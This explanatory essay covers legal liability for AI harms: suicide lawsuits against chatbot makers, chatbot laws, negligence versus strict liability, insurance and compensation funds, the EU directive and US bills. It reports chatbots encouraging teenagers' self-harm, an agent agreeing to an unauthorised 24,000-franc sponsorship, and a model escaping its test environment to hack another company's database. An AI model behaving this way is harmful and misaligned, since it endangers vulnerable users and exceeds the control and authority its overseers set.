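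In a November suit against Google, parents in North Carolina allege that their 13-year-old daughter discussed suicidal thoughts with its AI for months on a school-issued laptop before the school told them. Love (2026) reports in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* that Google turned AI tools off by default for school accounts that week. But if a school switches Google Search back on, it has to accept the AI features that come with it. A safe default is less useful if people have to give up an everyday tool to keep it.

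### Duty

The plaintiffs' case that OpenAI owed a duty of care is strongest when the user is the victim. A maker ordinarily owes that duty to the people who use its product, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that suicidal users were unforeseeable because it has estimated how many there are. Section 230 also helps OpenAI less than it helped Facebook, because OpenAI's own system generates the replies.

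Some plaintiffs add a claim for negligent undertaking, as in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). This rule requires someone who takes on protecting another person to do it carefully. OpenAI's detectors and crisis referrals could therefore support the claim, though a company with no safeguards would have a weaker defense on whether it breached its duty of care.

OpenAI's best argument is the traditional view that suicide is a free choice. That argument is weaker when the user is a child, and weaker still if the chatbot encouraged the suicide.

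OpenAI is in a stronger position when a user harms someone else. A woman sued it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. As in *Thompson*, the duty to warn may depend on whether the gunman had identified a target.

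Both kinds of claim can arise from one conversation history. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. A state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case is about whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to make the federal case wait for the state case to finish (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). OpenAI could owe Soelberg a duty because he was its customer without owing one to his mother, who may have had no contact with the company.

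### Breach

The Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This may be their best evidence of carelessness. If they prove it, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical. Assessing a teenager's state of mind is harder than blocking a request for song lyrics, but 377 flagged messages would suggest that the software had already done much of that assessment.

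The Volokh Conspiracy notes that in four of the first eight coordinated cases, the plaintiffs also try to prove negligence by alleging a breach of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" makes this difficult, because a company that releases a faulty chatbot does not usually intend anybody to die.

OpenAI can reply that clinicians disagree about the right response, that any detector misses some people, and that a chatbot that refuses to discuss despair could leave some users with nobody to talk to. These are good answers to the claim that OpenAI should have caught every case, but they don't explain why a conversation would continue unchanged after hundreds of warnings.

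### Cause

OpenAI's strongest defense in *Raine* is causation. If Adam Raine had been suicidal for years and the people around him had not responded, he might have died even without ChatGPT. His parents have to show that he would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken more care.

They have much better records than Kaley had against Meta. The transcripts contain his timestamped messages and the chatbot's replies, so a jury can see whether his plans became more definite after particular replies. The transcripts still cannot show what he would have done if the replies had been different.

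OpenAI's account of his history could also hurt its defense, because the messages that show he was already at risk also show that its system had received warnings about him. That helps his parents prove breach. In the Habib case, the family's lawyers say the police found no other cause for the boy's death, which helps the family on causation. But a healthy boy discussing philosophy would have given a detector much less to notice, which makes breach harder to prove.

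### Laws written for chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user, which arguably includes general-purpose ones. As enacted, it requires operators to:

- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts;
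- tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- report every year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made.

A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, but it leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

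These duties make breach easier to prove. A plaintiff can point to a missing protocol instead of arguing about what a reasonable company would have done, though she still has to show that the violation injured her. But the duties rely too heavily on referrals. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT pointed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so a chatbot could satisfy a referral rule while its other replies made a user worse. Counting referrals won't detect that harm, and a high count could mean either good detection of users at risk or many false alarms.

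Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote on 30 November 2026 that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care covering reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, and to require safety tests with published results. It argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and that OpenAI would probably have caught the failings Common Sense Media found if such a duty had existed. But OpenAI had itself described the problem with long conversations in August 2025, so requiring companies to fix what tests find before release would achieve more than requiring them to test.

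Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter rule in October 2025, a ban on AI companions for minors. The ban would remove the hazard for children if age checks worked, but it would also take away a companion that some of them may find helpful.

### When the chatbot can act

A chatbot's words do harm only through what someone does after reading them. An agent is an AI system that can also use tools, for instance to send messages, buy things or change a calendar. It could book the student a doctor's appointment, but it could also cancel one or tell her friends not to visit, and it may finish before she has had time to reconsider.

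Designers can deal with this by treating conversation and actions separately. If the detector flags her, the agent can keep talking to her but delay purchases, messages to other people and anything else that would be hard to undo. The delay restores some of the friction that the technology removed, and it causes only minor inconvenience to somebody flagged by mistake, such as a parcel arriving a day late.

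It is harder to work out who is responsible when an AI agent does something its user didn't authorise. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. If a companion chatbot drifts towards encouraging self-harm without being told to, Yao would apply strict product liability. California's AB 316 already prevents companies from escaping liability just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

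This approach depends on somebody keeping the log. Yao would make logging part of the developer's duty of care. But a model's developer may see only the text that goes in and out of the model, while the agent's operator has the record of what the agent bought or sent. Each should keep its own part of the log, and the operator should be able to reconstruct the sequence of events.

Existing law only partly requires this. Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging, and makers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Many chatbots and personal assistants are not high-risk under the act. Six months may also be too short, since Garcia sued eight months after her son's death. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and a judge can penalise it for destroying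 them. That duty may begin only after the family learns that the conversations exist.

Keeping everything for years would create another danger, because the logs would contain a teenager's most private thoughts. An operator could reduce that danger by encrypting old logs and opening them only for the user, her family after her death, or a court.

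## Choosing between negligence, strict liability and immunity

Adam Raine's parents have to prove that OpenAI was careless. A legislature could remove that requirement for families like theirs by making AI companies pay for the harm their products do, however careful the companies were. Or it could bar the lawsuits and compensate the families from a fund. Judges can make part of this choice too, since they decide whether software counts as a product and which activities are so dangerous that care is no defence.

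### Who bears the remaining injuries

In the earlier example of a product with two possible safeguards, a careful maker had to add safeguard A but could leave out the more expensive safeguard B. Nine people a year still get hurt, at a loss of $3 million each, or $27 million in all.

Under negligence, those nine people bear the loss themselves. If the law made the maker pay for every injury, the maker would owe them $27 million but would choose the same safeguards, because A would cost $4 million and save $9 million in compensation, while B would cost $10 million and save $6 million. The rule can, however, affect whether the product stays on the market. Suppose sales bring in $20 million a year after all other costs. Under negligence, the maker pays for A, keeps $16 million and continues selling the product, although A and the remaining injuries together cost $31 million. If it also had to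 pay for the injuries, it would lose $11 million a year and stop selling.

Withdrawing the product is the right result if it is worth only $20 million in total. But if it also brings $15 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for it, its total value is $35 million, and society loses when the maker withdraws it. Supporters and critics of strict liability for AI disagree largely about how much weight to give these benefits.

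In practice strict liability is narrower than this, and a legislature has other options too:

| Rule | Who pays | What the injured person must prove | Incentive for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A careless maker; otherwise the victim | Duty, carelessness, cause and damage | Take precautions that are worth their cost |
| Strict product liability | The maker or seller of a defective product | A defect, cause and damage | Remove defects, or charge enough to cover the injuries |
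| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity | That the activity's special danger caused the harm | Take precautions, and do less of the activity |
| Immunity with a compensation fund | The fund, usually from a levy on the product | An injury the fund covers | Keep selling; improve safety only if the levy depends on it |
| Regulation before release | The maker, for tests and safeguards | Nothing, but regulation alone pays no compensation | Meet the standard, and perhaps do no more |

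Strict liability would still require plaintiffs to prove cause, which is the hardest problem in cases of amplified harm. The girl's parents would not have to show that the video app's maker was careless, but they would have to show that the app made their daughter ill. In the earlier example, 26,000 users fell ill, only 6,000 of them because of the app. A fund could pay all 26,000 about $23,000 each from a $600 million levy on the maker, without having to work out which illnesses the app caused.

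### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and agents. Most scholars who write about AI liability want a stricter rule.

One of his reasons is that negligence covers almost anything a developer does. A developer can cause harm without selling anything, for instance if thieves copy a badly protected model. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into a database belonging to another company, Hugging Face. Product liability normally applies only to things a company has sold or distributed, so it might not cover such an incident.

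His other main reason is that a court deciding what was reasonable can count benefits to other people. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Its answers prevent 50 accidental overdoses a year, but two people use them to harm themselves. If the developer had to pay whenever an answer contributed to harm, it would owe damages for those two people and earn almost nothing from preventing the overdoses, so it would probably make the chatbot refuse such questions. Under negligence, the developer can argue that providing the answers was reasonable because they prevented 50 overdoses.

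Supporters of strict liability reply that governments can subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether to give a particular kind of answer. The developer would still save money by refusing, and no government could set a separate subsidy for every useful thing a chatbot might say. This argument is convincing for a general-purpose model but less so for the video app's recommender, because most of the recommender's value goes to the app's users and owner.

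A negligence rule can also discourage useful products, because juries make mistakes and even a careful company has to pay lawyers to defend it. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early.

He also wants courts to extend the duty of care. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, she may have no claim in negligence, because her loss is purely financial. Under his proposal, developers would have to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them.

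### A malfunction rule

Proving carelessness usually takes experts, and an injured person may struggle to find independent ones. Ramakrishnan points out that many outside testers of AI models used to work for the companies they test, and that they depend on those companies for access.

He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, a jury could conclude from that alone that the developer was careless. Negligence law already has a similar rule for accidents that seldom happen unless somebody was careless. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and he did not have to show what the warehouse staff had done wrong. A stronger version of the proposal would make the developer prove that it took care.

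Courts would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several tests, including whether the behaviour would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it, and whether it violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself would meet both tests. One that gives a doctor a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would meet neither, so the patient would still have to prove negligence.

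This rule would help the Raines prove breach but not causation. It would do nothing for the girl with the eating disorder, because a person who showed someone a dieting video would commit no crime, and the app did what its designers intended. A rule based on malfunction misses harm from technology that works as intended, as does FMEA, the hazard analysis that starts from failures.

### Weil's case for strict liability

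Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for any damage from flying rubble, even if they took every precaution. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI in much the same way.

Under a widely used American test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Weil thinks training the most advanced models is clearly not in common use, because it takes so much computing power, but he expects people to dispute whether the risk is great enough.

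Ramakrishnan sees two legal obstacles to applying strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI developers. Courts have generally applied this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so a gun shop is not strictly liable for a shooting. Dangerous AI capabilities will also become more common as other developers catch up, and courts are less likely to apply the rule to common activities. A legislature could overcome both obstacles by statute, but it would have to specify which capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems abnormally dangerous, while one that finds mistakes in simple code does not. Many models fall in between, and to classify them a court would have to weigh risks against benefits, much as it does in negligence.

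Ramakrishnan reports Weil's main argument against negligence, which is that negligence depends on finding a precaution the developer should have taken. If a model does something that nobody knew how to predict or prevent, there may be no such precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court took that view of medicines in 2014, holding that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

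That answers Weil's argument in cases where the developer knew the model might be dangerous when it released it. It does not help a victim if the risk looked small and the benefits large, because releasing the model was then reasonable. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate that victim, if it had the money.

### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion develops a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is

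1% × $100 billion = $1 billion.

But the firm can lose only what it owns, so the loss it expects from liability is

1% × $1 billion = $10 million.

Now suppose a precaution would halve the risk. It would save other people $500 million on average. Under strict liability it would save the firm only $5 million, because half the risk would remain. In negligence it could save the firm the whole $10 million, since a court would find that a firm which took the precaution had been careful. Whether the firm buys it depends on the price:

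| Price of the precaution | Worth buying for society? | Does the firm buy it under strict liability? | Does the firm buy it in negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $8 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| $50 million | Yes | No | No |

Ramakrishnan uses this kind of reasoning to argue that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. The table supports him, but only for precautions costing between $5 million and $10 million. Precautions costing between $10 million and $500 million would also be worth buying, but the firm rejects them under both rules.

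His own illustration has the same weakness. A developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million on a basic safety programme that leaves a 1 percent risk, $50 million on an advanced one that leaves 0.5 percent, or $200 million on a comprehensive one that leaves 0.1 percent. The comprehensive programme costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so a court applying the Hand formula should require it. But a developer with the basic programme faces an expected loss of only $50 million (1 percent of its $5 billion), so its total cost is $60 million, less than the $200 million it would spend on the comprehensive programme. A negligence rule would lead it to take more care only if the court accepted the advanced programme as good enough.

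Ramakrishnan agrees that liability of any kind is inadequate for harm on this scale. He adds that a developer facing ruin after one disaster might take even bigger risks, since it would have little left to lose.

Compulsory insurance can reduce the problem. If the firm worth $1 billion had to carry $20 billion of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out $200 million, or $100 million if the firm took the precaution. An insurer that checked whether the firm had taken it could cut the premium by $100 million, which is more than the $50 million the precaution costs. Weil favours insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for his talk.

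It is hard to set a premium for AI catastrophes because insurers have no records of them, as they do for car crashes. If the real risk were 0.01 percent, a premium based on 1 percent would be a hundred times too high and could drive a useful firm out of business. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

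### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a different way to make developers take account of harm they could never pay for. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as those where a system did limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been catastrophic. For example, an AI agent that shut down one clinic's computers might have been able to shut down every hospital in the country.

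In the example, the firm escapes $99 billion of a $100 billion loss, so the liability missing from its calculations is 1 percent of $99 billion, or $990 million. If the same flaw causes ten small accidents a year on average, a court could add $99 million to the damages for each accident. The firm would then have a strong reason to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

The scheme depends on such accidents being frequent. If a small accident had only a one in five chance of happening before the catastrophe, the court would have to add $4.95 billion, which the firm could not pay either. A post from the Institute for Law & AI accepts that liability works badly for these risks when warning shots are unlikely.

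Courts would also struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in 2007 it barred juries from using them to punish defendants for harm to people outside the case. A legislature might avoid some of these limits by imposing a fee on risky models instead. A developer who expects to pay $99 million extra for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it.

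### The vaccine fund

In the early 1980s parents sued American makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, alleging that it had damaged their children's brains. Two of the three makers stopped selling it. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation fund and giving vaccine makers broad protection from liability.

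A tax on each vaccine dose, 75 cents for every disease it prevents, pays for the fund. Families don't have to prove carelessness or a defect. If an injury is on an official list and appears within a set time after vaccination, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. Awards for pain and suffering cannot exceed $250,000. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. Families must apply to it before suing, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design at all.

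The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, credits this protection with reviving the vaccine market. But the tax gives makers no reason to improve safety, because it is 75 cents however safe the vaccine is. Regulators have to supply that incentive by testing vaccines before approval and monitoring them afterwards.

A fund for social media like the one for vaccine injuries would pay people who could never win in court, but the model suits social media less well in other respects. Vaccines prevent disease even in people who never pay for them, and doctors can list the rare injuries they cause. Nobody has an equivalent list for recommendation algorithms, and no regulator approves the algorithms before release. If Congress gave platforms immunity in return for a flat levy, platforms would have less reason to change their designs than they do now. A levy that rose with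 measured harm would be better, but it would require the same estimates of harm that courts find difficult to make.

### Pooled liability for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with harm too large for one company to pay for. Each American nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. With roughly 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide what else to do for the victims.

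The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other operators' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants and compare their performance, though fear of stricter regulation probably played a part too.

The cap leaves much of the cost of a major disaster uncovered. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. A cap also subsidizes operators, because they do not pay for the worst risks they create.

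AI developers could form a similar pool, and each would then want its rivals to be careful. But nuclear operators run similar reactors under a regulator that licenses every plant, while AI companies keep their methods secret and compete to release models first. Without inspections, a reckless developer could rely on careful ones to pay most of the damages.

### Does liability make products safer or rarer?

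In *Technology Issues and Product Liability* (1994), Richard Morrow described engineers' fears that courts would hold them liable for designs that met industry standards and that lawyers would use their design records against them. He thought American companies might be abandoning good ideas as a result, but acknowledged critics who found little evidence of this. Economists have since produced better evidence, although it comes from quite specific industries.

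Makers of small aircraft had complained for years about lawsuits over old planes. American production fell from nearly 18,000 planes in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, when Congress barred most claims against makers once a plane is 18 years old. In a study published in 2012, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared accident rates before and after planes reached that age. The probability of an accident fell by about 14 percent when the makers' liability ended. Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful after they could no longer expect the maker to pay. For instance, they made fewer night flights and filed more flight plans.

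The result suggests that liability can make users less careful, but it is little evidence of whether liability makes designs safer. The planes were already 18 years old, so their makers could not redesign them. Pilots also have unusual control over their own safety and may die if they make a mistake. A 13-year-old on a social media app has much less control, and the chance of winning a lawsuit is unlikely to make her parents less careful.

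Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the opposite change, a sudden increase in liability. Around 1990 Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont eventually won nearly all the cases, but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found in a 2022 paper that patenting of implants fell by about 36 percent relative to other medical technologies. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from liability.

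The figure measures patents, so it does not show how much health was lost. It does show that liability can harm an industry by frightening its suppliers. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model to hospitals is in a somewhat similar position, although it earns far more from each customer than DuPont did from each implant and can keep monitoring its product. Since DuPont mostly won, the damage came from the cost of defending against weak claims. That supports Ramakrishnan's suggestion to dismiss such claims early more than it supports immunity.

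In an earlier study, from 2017, Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell when American states limited damages against doctors and hospitals. A likely reason is that doctors buy some devices to avoid injuring patients, and lower damages made those devices less valuable. Liability can therefore encourage some inventions while discouraging others.

### When it pays not to know

If a developer studies how its chatbot affects suicidal users, the research could become the best evidence that the chatbot causes harm and that the company knew, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan warns that liability therefore discourages companies from investigating risks and publishing what they find. This is especially worrying in AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

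Liability can affect how a developer releases a model. Letting anyone download the model is riskier than running it on the developer's own servers, but it can make the developer less likely to be held liable, because a victim may never learn which model a hacker used, let alone prove it. If the developer runs the model itself, its logs may contain evidence that the hacker used it.

Strict liability would not solve this problem. Evidence of carelessness would matter less, but evidence of cause would matter more, because proving cause would go further towards winning the case. Lawsuits do bring some information to light, though usually after people have been hurt. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that they have helped start car recalls.

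He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had not looked for the danger or hired independent auditors. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable. That threat might influence people who would otherwise risk only the company's money.

He concludes that the government should also require developers to investigate and reduce risks before they cause harm, and to let independent experts check the work. In 2024 he wrote that such regulation might be premature, but he now says highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. California and New York already require the largest developers to adopt safety protocols for catastrophic risks. Those laws are much weaker than the rules for approving new drugs, since a developer can release a model without a regulator's permission.

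Regulation before release also has an advantage for amplified harm. A regulator could make the video app's maker test its recommender on simulated users who linger on dieting clips, without having to prove that the recommender made any particular girl ill. But a regulator may delay useful products or set the wrong test. Keeping negligence claims alongside regulation gives makers a reason to do more than the minimum and lets victims recover damages when the regulator has missed something.

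### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has chosen strict product liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

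An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A company also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they result from its updates or its failure to supply a security update.

Several rules make these things easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, which resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal. If a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the injured person may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

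The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a person with a false welfare debt would gain nothing from it. The girl's eating disorder is a kind of harm it covers, but her parents would face familiar problems. The company could blame the clips rather than the software, because the directive does not treat information as a product, and a 23 percent chance that the app caused her illness would not make a causal link likely.

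It is also less strict than Weil would want. A company can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence could protect a developer whose model behaved in a way no one could have predicted.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims that require proof of fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose losses fall outside the product directive, such as a worker rejected by a biased hiring tool, therefore depend on each country's rules of proof and on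 other laws, including those against discrimination.

### Whether existing American law is enough

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that AI's creators are "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

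Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives the fullest defence of leaving the law alone. He argues that since the printing press, people have greeted new technologies with wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. In his view, legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, large companies influence the rules meant for them, and agencies are slow to correct outdated ones. He adds that general laws on fraud, contracts and torts already apply to AI, and that judges can adapt them case by case. He accepts that some change may be necessary but thinks it should be "rare, modest, and general".

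His history is a good reason to avoid rules about particular features, because a maker can satisfy such rules while the harm continues. But existing law includes specific statutes, such as Section 230, as well as general principles. Leaving that statute in place is also a choice about who pays for harm. And judges cannot adapt the law quickly when companies settle, as they did in *Garcia*.

Kevin Frazier doubts that courts should rely on existing tort law for AI at all yet. He thinks that AI norms are too new and that different rules in each state would burden small developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to him. But Weil himself told Bloomberg, as Stanciuc reports, that existing law might leave no one liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The main US hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to show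 when an agent acts on its own.

### Bills before Congress and the states

To fill that gap, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal cases (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage, while a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and had not added reasonable safeguards (葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The developer test is close to ordinary negligence, but with the possibility of prison. Hawley disagrees with much of his party and the White House on this, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

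Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is stricter, as it would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. It would therefore matter most to people who never chose to use the AI system that hurt them. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would similarly make developers strictly liable to non-users for conduct that would be a tort if a human had done it.

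The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI nationwide. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) lists its four kinds of claim: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express promise, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent (National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025)), so a victim would not go uncompensated just because the developer had gone bankrupt.

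A later Senate bill includes similar legal claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* notes that the bill would cover financial, reputational and psychological harm, which negligence law often leaves out. This coverage may help victims of amplified harm more than strict liability would.

Some proposals would instead limit developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish how the tools work and what their limits are. The protection would not cover recklessness. The bill has no compensation fund, so an injured patient would have to get compensation from the doctor or go without. It would reward openness, which ordinary liability can discourage, but it would leave the doctor responsible for errors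 that only the developer can fix.

Contracts can shift responsibility in the same direction without a statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or repair the underlying model. It has published a model bill under which developers of the most powerful systems would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Such a bill would also need an insurance requirement, because a developer worth $1 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of harm.
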